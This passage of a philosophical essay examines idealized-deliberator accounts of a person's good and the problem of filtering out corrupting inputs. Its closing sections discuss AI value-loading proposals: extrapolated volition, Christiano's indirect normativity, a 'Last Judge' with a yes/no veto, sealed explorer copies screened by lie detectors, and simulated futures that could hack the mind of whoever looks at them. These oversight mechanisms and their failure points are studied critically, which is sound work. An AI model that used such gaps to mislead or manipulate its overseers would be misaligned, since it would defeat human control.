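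A theory of the idealized deliberator can't easily borrow this solution, because it is about the good of the actual person, who isn't fully informed. If informing the civil servant changes what he cares about, his informed desires may be no better a guide to what he values now than the green chameleon is to the color of the red one. Treating the informed self as an adviser, as Railton does, reduces the problem, but the information has still changed the adviser.

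Wright's requirements concern judgments, and full-information accounts usually appeal to desires, so applying one to the other takes some adaptation. The obvious equation is this:

If *p* has the relevant information, reasons well and has met nothing corrupting, then (*x* is valuable for *p* ↔ *p* values *x*)

If "corrupting" means "likely to make her value the wrong things", the equation is trivial. It would be true even if value had nothing to do with her attitudes, because the clause about corruption is a "whatever it takes" condition that rules out every way she could go wrong. The clause also presupposes the facts about value that her attitudes are supposed to determine, since nobody can judge whether the egoist novel is corrupting without knowing those facts.

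In a 1988 paper, Wright reached the same conclusion about a similar clause. His example is the judgment that a remark by Jones was culpably insensitive. A good judge of this would consider Jones's motives and what he could have foreseen, make no mistakes of logic or non-moral fact, and give the question her full attention. She would also have to be "a morally-suitable subject", with the right principles or sentiments. We can't pick out such a person without already knowing something about which remarks are insensitive, and once we have picked her out, it is hard to see how she could be wrong. Wright concluded that the comparison between moral qualities and colors is misconceived.

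A theorist could replace the word "corrupting" with a list of exclusions that anyone can apply, as Brandt did. The conditions then have content without presupposing any facts about value. But we can no longer know that the equation is true by reflecting on the concept. A person can fully understand what it means for something to be valuable for her and still wonder whether she would value the right things after avoiding everything on Brandt's list. Brandt could answer that he is replacing the ordinary concept, which is the defense that Enoch leaves open. But he must then accept whatever the list produces, including the alcoholic's craving.

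So premise 4 depends heavily on the word "adequate". Neutral standards of corruption exist, but they look inadequate to someone who already thinks that the craving is bad for the alcoholic, or that the slaveholder ought to hear the abolitionists. A theorist willing to accept every result of a neutral filter can reject the premise and avoid the circle. But most people become interested in filters because they can't accept some result.

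### Presuming that nothing has gone wrong

Wright finds a way to save one clause that looks like "whatever it takes". He thinks that what a person intends ordinarily depends on what she judges she intends, provided she isn't deceiving herself. People can deceive themselves in endless ways, so this proviso seems to rule out error by stipulation. In *Rails to Infinity* (2001), he therefore takes it out of *C* and treats it as a presumption. We assume that people know their own intentions until we have evidence to the contrary, such as when someone announces that she intends to give up smoking and then buys two hundred cigarettes. With this change, we can't know in advance that the equation is true, but we can reasonably believe it.

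We might likewise presume that a deliberator is uncorrupted until something suggests otherwise. This works quite well for the alcoholic. If he insists that he cares only about drink but writes to his daughter every week, his conduct doesn't fit what he says.

The egoist says that she cares about nobody else, and she behaves accordingly. Nothing she does counts against the presumption, so the novel passes the filter. If we treated the conflict between her new values and her old ones as evidence of corruption, we would have to do the same for the slaveholder who becomes an abolitionist. The smoker's announcement and her shopping, by contrast, belong to one person at one time, so we can learn something from the mismatch without taking sides.

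### Definition, regress and adjustment

Premise 5 is too strong. The altruist has values before anybody idealizes her, and she could use them to choose a filter. Those values can be good enough for that choice even if she still needs a deliberator, just as a person can be competent to choose a doctor without being competent to treat herself. We still need to ask what kind of circularity remains once we allow her to use the values she has.

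A definition can be circular. Suppose a theorist defines corrupting inputs as those that lead the deliberator away from her true values, and defines her true values as those she would have after learning everything except the corrupting inputs. Let *C(v)* now be the filter that keeps out whatever would corrupt a person whose true values were *v*. Her true values must then satisfy

*v* = *V(p, C(v)(T))*

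If *v* is altruism, the filter excludes the novel and she remains an altruist, so altruism satisfies the equation. If *v* is egoism, the filter admits the novel and she becomes an egoist, so egoism satisfies it too. The definition is consistent but doesn't determine her values. Each filter is self-ratifying, because she would endorse it if she held the values it produces.

Using a word on both sides of an equation doesn't always cause this problem. The word "red" appears on both sides of Wright's equation for red, and he sees no harm in it, because he isn't trying to define redness in other terms and his conditions don't presuppose which things are red. A filter could also mention value harmlessly, but doing so becomes a problem when nobody can apply the filter without first knowing which things are valuable for the person.

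Trying to avoid the circular definition by letting a better-informed version of the altruist choose the filter leads to an infinite regress. That version learned what she knows through a filter of her own, which an even better-informed version should have chosen, and so on.

An endless supply of possible checks is sometimes harmless. A bookkeeper can check a column of figures as often as she likes. If each check catches 90 percent of the remaining errors, three checks leave one in a thousand of the original errors, and she can reasonably stop. This works because the column has a correct total whether or not anybody checks it. On the constitutive view, there are no errors to catch until someone has chosen the version of the altruist whose conclusions set the standard. Any version we choose could have had another year to think, or had another version check her conclusions.

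The theorist can stop the regress by declaring one version final, or by starting with the actual person. She then has to defend a stopping point that no further deliberator has approved. She could also hope that further checks would eventually make no difference, but this is the hope for convergence again, applied to the people choosing the filters.

Reflective equilibrium avoids both the circular definition and the regress. The altruist begins with two firm opinions, that the novel would corrupt her and that the case for abolition wouldn't corrupt the slaveholder. She first tries giving the earlier self a veto, but that would let the slaveholder block the case for abolition, so she changes the rule to let in anything that shows a person what he is doing to others. The new rule also lets in testimony from some people who found her help humiliating, and after hearing them she thinks less of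 one kind of generosity. Her values and her filter have changed each other, but she hasn't defined either in terms of the other, and she had a reason for each change.

People solve crosswords similarly. Each answer supports the answers that cross it, and a sensible solver is ready to revise any of them. Nobody thinks it is bad reasoning to use 4 across to work out 2 down and then treat 2 down as confirmation of 4 across.

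However, the setter of a crossword already has a solution, while on the constitutive view there isn't one until the person has finished. There may also be more than one way to finish, as some crosswords can be completed with two different sets of answers. A slaveholder who starts from the firm opinion that some people are born to serve could adjust his rules and judgments as patiently as the altruist and end up with a filter that excludes abolitionist arguments. The adjusting also takes time, and what happens to the person during it can affect the result. If the altruist reads the novel halfway through, the remaining adjustments will probably favor it.

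The argument therefore shows that the definition is circular only for theorists who hold the constitutive view and explain corruption in terms of the deliberator's finished values. The infinite regress arises only for those who require an idealized deliberator to approve every filter before anyone uses it. A theorist who starts from a person's present convictions and is willing to revise the filter avoids both problems.

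In the altruist's case, the argument establishes only the weaker claim that she used some values to choose the filter and might have chosen differently if she had started with others. She can keep the novel from her idealized self without reasoning in a circle. But if that self turns out to be an altruist, she learns very little about whether to remain one, because she chose the filter partly to get that result.

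## Filters chosen by the person's own standards

The altruist who keeps the egoist novel from her idealized self at least chose the filter herself. Anyone who thinks that a person's good depends on her own attitudes may want those attitudes to determine the filter too. But her attitudes change as she learns, so it matters which version of her chooses. She could choose as she is now, or leave the choice to her idealized self. She could also proceed gradually, with each version of her approving the next small change.

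### Caring what a better judge would want

Many philosophers think that nothing can be good for a person if it would not appeal to her at all. Hawkins (2019), in *Internalism and Prudential Value*, quotes Railton, who thought that denying this would give us "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Railton allowed that the person might have to be rational and aware before she felt any attraction. Even so, it is hard to see what would guarantee the attraction when the best life for someone would require her to change a great deal.

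Hawkins gives the example of Martha, an artist with recurrent depression. A medication would end the depression, but it would also alter her personality slightly and make her art much worse. She could then have healthy relationships and succeed at other things she would find just as rewarding. Suppose this is the best life open to her. Even when she isn't depressed and has an accurate description of that life, Martha may feel no wish to live it, because she can't see the medicated woman as herself.

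Connie Rosati's two-tier internalism, from her 1996 paper "Internalism and the Good for a Person", looks for a less direct connection. As Hawkins explains it, the medication is the best choice for Martha only if two conditions hold:

- Under ideally authoritative conditions, in which her judgment can't go wrong, Martha would want her actual self to take the medication. She has to consider the question as someone about to step into her actual self's position.
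- Under ordinary optimal conditions, Martha cares what she would want under the ideal ones. Ordinary optimal conditions are those most of us are in most of the time. They exclude being asleep, drunk, delusional, clinically depressed or in the grip of intense emotion.

It is therefore enough that Martha cares what a better-placed version of herself would want for her, even if she doesn't want the medication today. If she learned that this version favored the medication, she would have some motivation to take it.

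Rosati meant this as a test for theories of a person's good, but it also suggests a way to choose a filter. The second condition gives the present person a say in whose advice matters. If the altruist, awake and sober, doesn't care what she would want after reading the egoist novel, an idealization that includes the novel has no authority for her. This excludes the novel without referring to altruism. It also lets Joe ignore his galaxy-sized self, provided he doesn't care what that self wants.

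Hawkins objects that people disagree about which conditions are authoritative. Maud, another character in her paper, is a religious ascetic who believes that pleasures come from the devil. Maud might trust the judgments she would make after a long fast and distrust any she made after a good dinner. Hawkins also points out that many calm and sober people will grant authority to judgments that are poorly informed or irrational. She concludes that no single set of conditions both reliably reveals people's good and has authority for everyone.

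This objection assumes that there are facts about Maud's good that her preferred conditions could miss. On the constitutive view, a theorist could give each person the conditions she accepts. Maud's good would then be whatever she would want after the fast, and it wouldn't matter that Martha would choose different conditions. But then nobody could say that Maud had chosen badly, even if her conditions ensured that she never found out what she was giving up.

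Hawkins proposes that something is good for a person at a given time only if she responds positively to it then, or would if she were aware of it. She doesn't have to care about it beforehand, so the medicated Martha's new life can meet this condition even if Martha now wants nothing to do with it. But the lives of the novel's readers and the bliss machine's users can meet it too. Hawkins offers it only as a necessary condition, so it doesn't imply that those lives are good for them, but it gives the altruist no grounds for filtering out the novel.

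### Letting the present self choose

Yudkowsky's definition of extrapolated volition includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated". He explains that a volition should take into account only those desires and aspects of someone's personality that she would want it to. If Fred hates Steve, for example, the process first determines whether Fred wants that hatred included in his volition, and only then what sort of AI his volition calls for. The hatred could therefore be excluded before it influenced anything else.

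The clause leaves open whether the wishes belong to Fred as he is or to an improved Fred. Yudkowsky seems to want both. He writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so somebody has to start with a procedure good enough to use in looking for a better one. Another clause lets the procedure rewrite or replace itself.

A theorist who relies on Fred as he is may find that Fred has no settled wish about the procedure. On most days he wants to decide things by cool argument, but after a funeral he thinks that cool argument misses whatever matters most. Yudkowsky calls this sort of self-contradiction "muddle". In his example, someone wouldn't want a banana if he got one but would complain if he didn't. Fred could be muddled in the same way about whether to include his anger in his volition. Asking which procedure he would prefer after some idealization can't settle the choice, because the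 theorist would already need a procedure for idealizing him.

What Fred does when he faces a hard question varies with his mood, his company and what he read last. A defender could say that he still has a method of working out his values, even if he couldn't describe it, and that his values are the answer it would give, like the answer to a long sum he hasn't finished. But someone would have to decide which of the variations belong to his method and which are slips. We can find the slip in a schoolboy's sum by checking each line against the rules of arithmetic, but we have no comparable way to decide whether Fred slipped after the funeral or on all the other days.

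Some people have no wishes about how their deliberation should be idealized. Yudkowsky doubts that a six-month-old baby's mind contains any plan to become an adult human. He thinks that plan comes from the baby's genes and parents, and that extrapolating only what is in the baby's mind might produce an enormously clever infant. He suggests that humanity might require such minds to grow into a suitable state before they choose for themselves. This is sensible, but someone other than the baby has to decide which state is suitable.

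Even when a person's wishes about procedure are clear, it isn't obvious why they should take priority over her other wishes. A woman might enjoy seeing a colleague fail and wish that she didn't. Most of us would side with her wish, and Goodin used similar cases to defend leaving some preferences out. But someone from a strict family might love dancing and wish that she didn't. If wishes about one's own desires always take priority, her idealized self will give up dancing, and many people would think that she had lost the better part of herself. We seem to side against the first woman's enjoyment because it is malicious, not because she wishes she didn't feel it.

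The wish to be consistent raises the same difficulty. The woman with the $10,000 would like her opinions about coats and drowning children to fit together, but she also cares about each of those opinions. A procedure that requires consistency lets this one wish eliminate others, when it could have been weighed against them. That may be justified, since a person with contradictory aims can defeat her own efforts, but her liking consistency isn't enough to justify it.

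The most serious objection is that a standard fixed by the altruist's present wishes doesn't allow for those wishes to be wrong. Suppose she decides that her idealized self should always prefer the simpler of two principles. She then learns that this would lead her to care no more about her brother than about a stranger. She might conclude that her brother matters no more than anyone else, or that her rule about simplicity was a mistake. If her earlier wish settles the procedure, she can't reach the second conclusion, because she has nothing left to judge the rule by. Reflective equilibrium would leave both conclusions open.

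We also think other people make mistakes of this kind. One man wants his idealized self to stop learning as soon as it meets anything that threatens his religion. Another is happy to let his idealized self stare at a pattern of pixels that could make it believe anything. If we say, as is natural, that neither man would have chosen his procedure had he known better, we leave the choice to a better-informed self.

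The altruist could try to avoid such mistakes by choosing a very open-ended filter, but she could then lose her concern for other people. One argument that she can't lose by choosing it is that if all reasonable filters lead to the same values, any of them will take her to the right place, and if they lead to different values, no destination is better than another, so it doesn't matter where she ends up. Somebody with no idea how to live may have little to lose from such a filter, but the second half of this argument leaves out what the altruist already cares about.

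She might therefore prefer a conservative filter, which helps her decide how much to give to strangers but never puts her commitment to altruism at risk. That seems reasonable if she has already thought hard about altruism. But the more certain she is about something, the less likely the filter is to correct her, whether her certainty comes from careful thought or from never having met anyone who disagreed.

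### Letting the idealized self choose

If the present self can choose badly, a theorist might let the idealized self decide which filter should have shaped her. A filter passes this test if it is self-ratifying, meaning that the idealized self it produces would choose it. The test is far too easy to pass, because the filter that admits the egoist novel and the one that excludes it are both self-ratifying.

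Suppose a filter leaves a person valuing one thing above all others, and she then asks which filter would have been best. The one she went through will look excellent to her, because it prepared her to pursue what she values. She will be glad to have avoided filters that would have led her to value something else. This is true whatever she values, so a woman brainwashed into wanting to make as many paperclips as possible would endorse her brainwashing.

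Passing the test also doesn't show that the result has much to do with the original person. The maker of paperclips may have had no interest in paperclips before the brainwashing, and her approval afterwards doesn't connect the result to who she was then.

Yudkowsky recognizes that different starting procedures may settle into different final ones, "each of them optimal under their own criterion". He suggests that the process could survey the possibilities to see whether one obviously stands out. If none does, he doesn't much mind which one results, as long as we end up in "a Nice Place to Live". But each endpoint will presumably count as nice by its own criterion. To exclude an endpoint full of paperclips, we have to apply a standard from outside it, and the most obvious candidate is what we care about now.

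Self-ratification does exclude some filters. Suppose a filter hides the lake house from the civil servant, and he emerges believing that nobody should ever keep relevant facts from anybody. When he finds out about the filter, he will condemn it. A filter that leads the person to condemn it is flawed, or at least its defenders must explain why he does. But passing this test doesn't show that a filter is right, just as a map with no contradictions may still be of an imaginary country.

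### A novel, a testimony and two projects

A simple example with invented numbers makes it easier to compare the present self's choice with the idealized self's.

A woman gives altruism a weight of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. She must choose between opening a free legal clinic and sailing around the world. She opens the clinic if the weight is above 0.5, sails if it is below 0.5, and has no preference at exactly 0.5. Her idealized self will take in both an egoist novel, which halves the weight, and the testimony of people who kept their homes because of a similar clinic, which moves the weight halfway to 1.

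If she reads the novel first, the weight falls from 0.7 to 0.35, and the testimony then raises it to 0.675. If she hears the testimony first, the weight rises to 0.85, and the novel then cuts it to 0.425. Her final values therefore depend on the order, and she opens the clinic in one case and goes sailing in the other.

For any starting weight *w*, the results are

novel, then testimony: ½ + *w*/4

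testimony, then novel: ¼ + *w*/4

In this model, the order determines which project she chooses, almost regardless of her original values. Unless she starts at exactly 0 or 1, she ends above 0.5 if the testimony comes last and below 0.5 if the novel comes last. A near-egoist who starts at 0.1 ends at 0.525 if the testimony comes last, and opens the clinic. Someone almost entirely altruistic who starts at 0.95 ends at 0.4875 if the novel comes last, and buys a boat.

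Going back over the material doesn't help either. If she keeps switching between the novel and the testimony, her weight settles into a swing between about two-thirds after each hearing of the testimony and about one-third after each reading of the novel, so the project still depends on which one she took in last.

Suppose each version of her judges a filter only by the project it leads to. The woman at 0.675 wants the clinic, so she endorses the order that put the testimony last. The woman at 0.425 wants to sail, so she endorses the order that put the novel last. Both filters are self-ratifying. We could also require each filter to be endorsed by the version of her that the other filter produces, but then neither would pass.

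The present self doesn't usefully break the deadlock. At 0.7 she wants the clinic, so she approves the order that leads to it. If she had started at 0.3, she would have wanted to sail and approved the other order. Either way, she approves only the filter that confirms the choice she had already made, so the reading doesn't help her decide.

She could try to be fair by combining the two orders. One method is to average their results. Another is to work out how much each item would change her original weight if she met it first, then apply both changes to that weight. If she starts at 0.7, the novel would subtract 0.35 and the testimony would add 0.15, leaving 0.50. The table compares the methods for a woman who starts at 0.7 and one who starts at 0.3.

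| Procedure | Result from 0.7 | Project | Result from 0.3 | Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel, then testimony | 0.675 | Clinic | 0.575 | Clinic |
| Testimony, then novel | 0.425 | Sailing | 0.325 | Sailing |
| Average of the two orders | 0.55 | Clinic | 0.45 | Sailing |
| Both first effects added | 0.50 | Tie | 0.50 | Tie |

Averaging and adding both treat the novel and the testimony alike, but their results differ. The average is ⅜ + *w*/4, which is above 0.5 exactly when *w* is, so averaging never changes anybody's project. Adding the first effects gives 0.50 whatever weight she starts with, so it always erases her original preference. If the woman at 0.7 judges by results, she has an obvious reason to prefer averaging. For a better reason, she would have to explain why averaging is fairer.

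### Approving one small step at a time

People often improve their judgment without settling what perfect judgment would be. An exhausted person decides to sleep before answering an angry letter, and in the morning she may decide to ask a friend for advice. Idealization could work the same way, with the present self approving one modest improvement, the slightly better self approving the next, and so on. For a whole society, the first improvements might be to remove the risk of extinction or the most destructive conflicts, so that people could think in peace.

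This avoids the worst fault of self-ratification, because each self gives her approval before the change. She also has to judge only a version of herself who is much like her. Yudkowsky counts a volition as less distant when firm steps lead to it. He also distinguishes volitions that a person would find blankly incomprehensible from those that would become obvious after enough education and argument. A series of small steps might turn some of the first kind into the second.

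The approach works best at the beginning, when there are obvious things to fix. Once the woman has slept, eaten and consulted her friend, the next improvement may be disputable. She may have to decide whether more empathy would make her a better judge or just a softer one. Even the early steps can favor some of her values over others. Suppose she is torn between her career and her family, and takes six quiet months at home to think it over. She will probably think more clearly, but the time with her family may also make her more inclined to choose them. Similarly, an early reform in a group may help people deliberate but also change who has the power to decide.

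If each step in the earlier example needs the approval of the woman's current self, and each self vetoes a step only if it leads directly to a project she disfavors, then at 0.7 the woman will refuse to read the novel first, since it would take her to 0.35 and she would go sailing. She will agree to hear the testimony first, but at 0.85 she will refuse the novel, which would take her to 0.425. Because she looks only one step ahead, she never reads the novel, even though reading it first and then hearing the testimony would have left her at 0.675, still wanting the clinic.

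Smaller steps create the opposite problem. Suppose that instead of the novel she reads a series of short extracts, each of which lowers the weight by 0.05. The first four take her from 0.70 to 0.50, and she objects to none of them because none makes her prefer sailing. At 0.50 she has no preference between the projects, so she has no reason to veto the next extract, which lowers the weight to 0.45. She now prefers sailing and has no objection to further extracts that preserve that preference.

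If each extract lowers the weight by 0.06, she goes from 0.70 to 0.64, 0.58 and 0.52. The next step would take her to 0.46, so the self at 0.52 blocks it and she keeps her clinic. These larger steps are safer here because they skip 0.50, not because of their size. Drops of 0.03 also stop at 0.52, while drops of 0.04 reach the tie at 0.50 and carry on. Someone who could vary the size of the drops could always get her to 0.50, for instance by following three drops of 0.06 with one of 0.02.

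Letting each self veto ties as well would stop a person from sliding into a project that her earlier self opposed. The drops of 0.05 would then stop at 0.55. But nobody who starts above 0.5 could ever get below it, however many steps she took and however good the arguments were, so she could never change her project. The same rule would keep a slaveholder from ever wanting to free his slaves.

Letting each self look further ahead doesn't solve the problem. If the woman at 0.70 can see that the extracts will eventually lead her to go sailing, she will veto the first of them. Her present self is then choosing the whole filter again.

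Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000, a case in which looking ahead might have done harm. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but he thinks most of them would recoil from interracial marriage and might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He asks, "should the past have a veto over the future?" Some people who might have accepted abolition when judging only the next change might have opposed it if they could see two centuries ahead.

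On the other hand, someone can approve every step in a series without approving the overall result. A driver who agrees twenty times to go one more mile may never have agreed to go twenty miles. Yudkowsky similarly points out that parts of an AI design that we trust separately may not deserve our trust when they work together. The altruist's first self may have good reason to trust the second, and the second to trust the third, without the first having any reason to trust the fiftieth.

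### Judging a procedure by how it works

The model makes these failures look more inevitable than they are. It puts everything the woman cares about on one scale and gives each item the same kind of effect every time. A real reader who had already heard the testimony might notice what the novel leaves out, and a second reading of a novel rarely affects anyone as much as the first. The model also assumes that each self can predict exactly how the next item will change her, which even psychologists can't do.

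The problem comes mostly from assuming that each self judges a step or a filter only by the project it leads to. On this assumption, the woman at 0.70 doesn't mind falling to 0.52, although she loses nine-tenths of the margin by which she preferred the clinic. She also doesn't care whether an extract changed her mind with a good argument or by wearing her down at three in the morning.

Suppose instead that she judges a procedure by features such as whether its claims are accurate, whether she was rested when she considered them, and whether each side had a chance to answer the other. Self-ratification is then harder. The woman at 0.675 may discover that somebody put the testimony last because they wanted her to open the clinic. She can condemn the procedure even though she still wants the clinic. If she had examined the procedure and found nothing wrong, her approval would have been some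 evidence in its favor, because she could have withheld it while being happy with the result.

The same change helps with small steps. She could veto the first extract because it relies on repetition and fatigue, even though a drop from 0.70 to 0.65 doesn't affect her project, and so stop the slide before it reaches the tie. The change also allows large improvements, since the slaveholder could accept testimony he can check and discuss even though it will reverse his project.

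Different versions of the woman might even agree on a procedure. In the model, the item that comes last decides the outcome, so all of them could regard a fixed order as unfair and prefer to choose the order by tossing a coin. The women at 0.425 and 0.675 could both accept the coin toss while hoping for different results. But the toss gives her only an even chance of each project, and few people would say that its result showed what was good for her. She would do better with a procedure in which neither item came last, such as a long discussion in which the novelist and the clients answered each other. We can't use the model to predict where that discussion would end, because it treats the two items as separate pushes in opposite directions.

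A feature of a rule that seems procedural may actually determine the result. For example, a rule that admits only what makes the reader more compassionate will always exclude the egoist novel. One way to detect this is to ask whether she would keep the rule if it favored sailing. A stronger test is for her to commit to a rule before she knows which project it will favor, much as some researchers register their method of analysis before they look at the data. Her present self may know little enough to do this, but a fully informed self can't, because she already knows where every procedure leads.

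These standards are still her own, so the earlier objections to her wishes about procedure still apply. She may value both calm and strong feeling, and have no settled view about which should prevail when she thinks about clinics. Her reading can also change her standards. If the novel persuades her that hearing both sides is a habit of timid people, her later self may reject both the discussion and the coin.

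## Who holds the filter: advisers, copies, programmers and AI systems

Somebody has to apply whatever rule the woman choosing between the clinic and the boat settles on. To keep the egoist novel from her, they must know that her rule excludes it, and the surest way to find out is to read it. But people who read it become egoists. They may then stop caring about her altruism, or sincerely believe that the book is sensible and that her rule was never meant to exclude it. This is the exposure problem. Whoever applies a filter must know enough about an item to exclude it, and knowing that much may have the effect the filter was meant to prevent.

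Courts deal with a mild version of this problem. If the police may have obtained a confession by threats, the judge looks into how they got it and decides whether the jury should hear it. If the judge excludes the confession, only the judge has been exposed to it. This works fairly well because reading such a confession doesn't usually make a judge approve of threats. The confession also stays in the record, so an appeal court can read it and disagree with the judge's decision.

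Some filters can be applied with less exposure to the material. The altruist has never opened the novel, but she knows its effects because she has seen what became of its readers. However, a rule that excludes items by their effects would treat the novel and the case for abolition alike, since both change people a great deal. A ban on fiction, which excludes items by type, would also keep the slaveholder from reading about the family at the auction. Someone who wants to treat these cases differently has to examine their content.

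Hiding an item may not be enough either, because the deliberator might work it out from what she still knows. *An argument against indirect normativity*, an online discussion, concerns "basilisks", ideas that are dangerous to the people who think of them. One participant calls an argument X and says that anyone who understands the two ideas behind it should be able to work it out in about five minutes. A filter that removed X but left those two ideas would not protect a deliberator for long.

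At least four parties could hold the filter, and they differ in who is exposed and who can put a mistake right.

| Who holds the filter | Who is exposed | Who judges | Who can correct an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fully informed adviser | The adviser | The adviser | Nobody as well informed |
| Copies of the person | The copies who explore | The copies who stay behind | The copies who stay behind |
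| The programmers of an extrapolation | The simulated people, and anyone who checks the result | The programmers beforehand, and perhaps one judge afterwards | The programmers, until they let the system run for good |
| An AI system that selects what people hear | The system, and anyone who audits it | The system | Its developers or auditors, if they can see what it withheld |

### The adviser who knows everything

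Railton's adviser is a good gatekeeper for the actual person, as when the dying mother's adviser recommends a slow letter. But nothing protects the adviser from the effects of what she learns. If full information has made the civil servant's adviser want the bribes, nobody is qualified to overrule him, because everyone else knows less than he does.

Sobel worried that an adviser accustomed to the best possible lives might see her actual self as brain-damaged and better off dead. This is hard for a filter to prevent, because nothing the adviser has encountered looks corrupting. The filter would have to keep out the best lives, which are the ones she most needs to know about.

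Suppose we rate lives on a scale where 0 means no better than not living. The actual woman's life rates 60, and the adviser has grown used to lives that rate 1,000. If the adviser considers the 60, she will want the woman to live. If she considers how far the woman's life falls short of what she is used to, she gets −940. Yudkowsky's suggestion that a deliberator should rank outcomes directly amounts to asking the adviser to use the 60. That is reasonable if the 60 is a fact that she can get right or wrong. On the constitutive view, the rating depends on what the adviser wants for the woman, so a theorist can't say that she has misread it.

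A reader commenting on Arbital's article on extrapolated volition proposes that the adviser have better knowledge and skills than the actual person, but only those the actual person could acquire with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see her actual self as misinformed, not disabled, and would know how to improve the situation. The reader thinks the adviser would not recommend death unless the actual person was already suicidal.

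This seems right for a woman of thirty who could learn most of what her adviser knows. A woman of eighty-five can't, so the result depends on how much extra time we imagine for her. With a few more years, her adviser may know too little to be much use, but with a million, the adviser may be as remote from her as galaxy Joe is from Joe.

### Sending copies ahead

The altruist could imagine many copies of herself instead of relying on one adviser. Some would read the novel in a sealed room while the rest stayed outside. The copies outside would still have her original values and could decide what to do with whatever came out of the room.

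One version of this arrangement uses a lie detector. A supervising copy locks a group of explorers in a secure room, where they pursue a risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. Each explorer then states, while connected to the lie detector, that she came across nothing dangerous. The supervisor reads the conclusion only if they all pass.

A lie detector would catch an explorer who knew that something had gone wrong and wanted to hide it. It would miss the readers of the egoist novel, who would sincerely report that they had found nothing dangerous, only an excellent book. The supervisor could instead ask whether they still care about other people as much as they used to, and the egoists would fail. But if a slaveholder's supervising copy asked his explorers whether they still accepted his right to own slaves, they would also fail once they had heard the case for abolition,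 and he would leave them locked in the room.

Using more explorers helps only if they react differently. Suppose the novel has corrupted them all, and each has a 10 percent chance of giving herself away. If these chances are independent, at least one of twenty explorers will give herself away about 88 percent of the time. But copies of one woman who have just read the same book may well give themselves away together or not at all, in which case twenty are hardly better than one. Extra explorers also cause false alarms. If each of twenty uncorrupted explorers independently has a 2 percent chance of failing the test by accident, the supervisor will discard about a third of the harmless conclusions.

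The supervisor also has to read something eventually. If the explorers report only "become an egoist", she has no reason to take the advice. If they include their reasons, she is exposed to whatever persuaded them. She can have another copy read the report first, but then she has to decide whether to believe that copy.

Still, the arrangement has an advantage that no real reader has. If one copy goes wrong, the others are unchanged and can still object to the exposure from the original point of view. The altruist and the egoist can also talk to each other, whereas a real person is only one of them at a time. They may not agree, and if they don't, the original values win because the copies outside control the room.

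*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) takes a related approach to specifying an AI's goal. A blog post, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, outlines the proposal as first modeling a single human brain mathematically, then describing an environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The AI's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) the brain comes up with. The post compares this to defining *n* as the number of primes below 2^(2^100). The definition is exact even though computing *n* is hopelessly difficult, and the hope is that the AI could at least approximate the answer.

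Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI.

The proposal leaves the choice of filter to the person inside. She could spend her first century designing sealed rooms or read the egoist novel on the first afternoon. Readers of *Formalizing value extrapolation*, an online post about the idea, disagreed about how much it achieved. One worried that a village fool would fail at the task and wondered how anyone could be sure a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Another thought we might as well try to solve the problem ourselves now as create an "army of uploads" (computer emulations of people) to solve it for us. *Extrapolating values without outsourcing* makes a similar complaint and favors working out how humans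 make decisions, then idealizing that procedure by its own criteria.

The complaint is partly fair, because the proposal doesn't say which inputs would corrupt anyone. But handing the problem to someone with more time still has some value. The programmers have to guess the hazards in advance, while the person inside can take precautions once she begins to notice them. She can't take precautions against the first hazard, though, and if it corrupts her badly enough, she won't want to guard against later ones.

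Copies also raise a moral problem that a deliberator who exists only in a definition does not. If a simulation is detailed enough to read a novel and be changed by it, it may be a person, whom the supervisor is holding in confinement. The designers could give her a very pleasant environment and let her live out her life there without influencing anything outside. They could instead use simulations too crude to be conscious. Yudkowsky considers this restriction and worries that it could systematically bias the extrapolation. For instance, it might prevent the process from working out what people would decide about which simulations are conscious, which would make the restriction an unintended filter.

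### The programmers and the last judge

In Yudkowsky's proposal, programmers write an "initial dynamic", the first procedure for working out what humanity would want. He calls them "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. But different starting procedures may settle into different final ones, and he admits that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a later online discussion, one contributor denies that all human values would end up in the same place after reflection. If that is right, the programmers can't avoid having a large influence.

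The programmers choose before the extrapolation starts, so the choice doesn't expose them to anything, but they also can't see what they are choosing. Yudkowsky would let the extrapolated volition decide whether to leave out influences such as trash-talk television, but the simulated people have to influence one another in some way from the start. If the first version includes the television, the people who later decide whether to exclude it will already have watched it for years.

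Yudkowsky is wary of fixing such things in advance. He considers a version that extrapolates people's compassion but not their hatred, and asks how the programmers decided that compassion was better. They used a human ability to make such judgments, and he would rather extrapolate that ability than its current conclusions. This is a good reason not to write a list of approved emotions, but it assumes that the ability will survive the extrapolation, and people want a filter because they fear it might not.

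He also offers a way for programmers to test their own choices. He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are building a superintelligence and honestly fear making a mistake. He asks what advice he would give them, and then tries to follow it himself. Telling them to program in his own values would be useless because they would refuse, but he could tell them to extrapolate what they would want if they knew more, and to include the rest of humanity.

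The test works well against filters that favor their designers. An abolitionist would not advise a slaveholder to exclude every argument he found corrupting, so she has a reason not to adopt that rule herself. But the test can't settle how long the deliberator should spend reading novels, or in what order to read them. Yudkowsky thinks that neither he nor the terrorists would know whether to trust very distant volitions, and that both would leave the question to less distant ones.

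Another safeguard is to look at the result before acting on it. Yudkowsky suggests the programmers might appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer 1 or 0. He isn't sure a judge will be necessary and leaves that question to a future theory of how to verify such a system. He thinks that until the system runs irrevocably, the programmers may stop it but not steer it.

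Arbital explains the case for such a narrow answer by imagining that the ancient Greeks had built the machine. If they looked at the result, they might be horrified that nobody in the future died gloriously in battle, and change it. If they refused on principle to look, a fault in the program might turn their world into paperclips. A judge who can only answer yes or no could prevent the paperclip outcome but couldn't add glorious battles to the future. Arbital suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn nothing else from him.

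Arbital also warns that just looking inside the simulated future could be dangerous, because it might contain things that directly hack the mind of anyone who sees them. The explosives stop a horrified judge from telling the programmers how to improve the result, but they don't protect against this kind of hacking, because a hacked judge will presumably answer 1. A wrong 0 is easier to recover from, at least for everyone outside the room, because the programmers can try again, while a wrong 1 may be impossible to undo.

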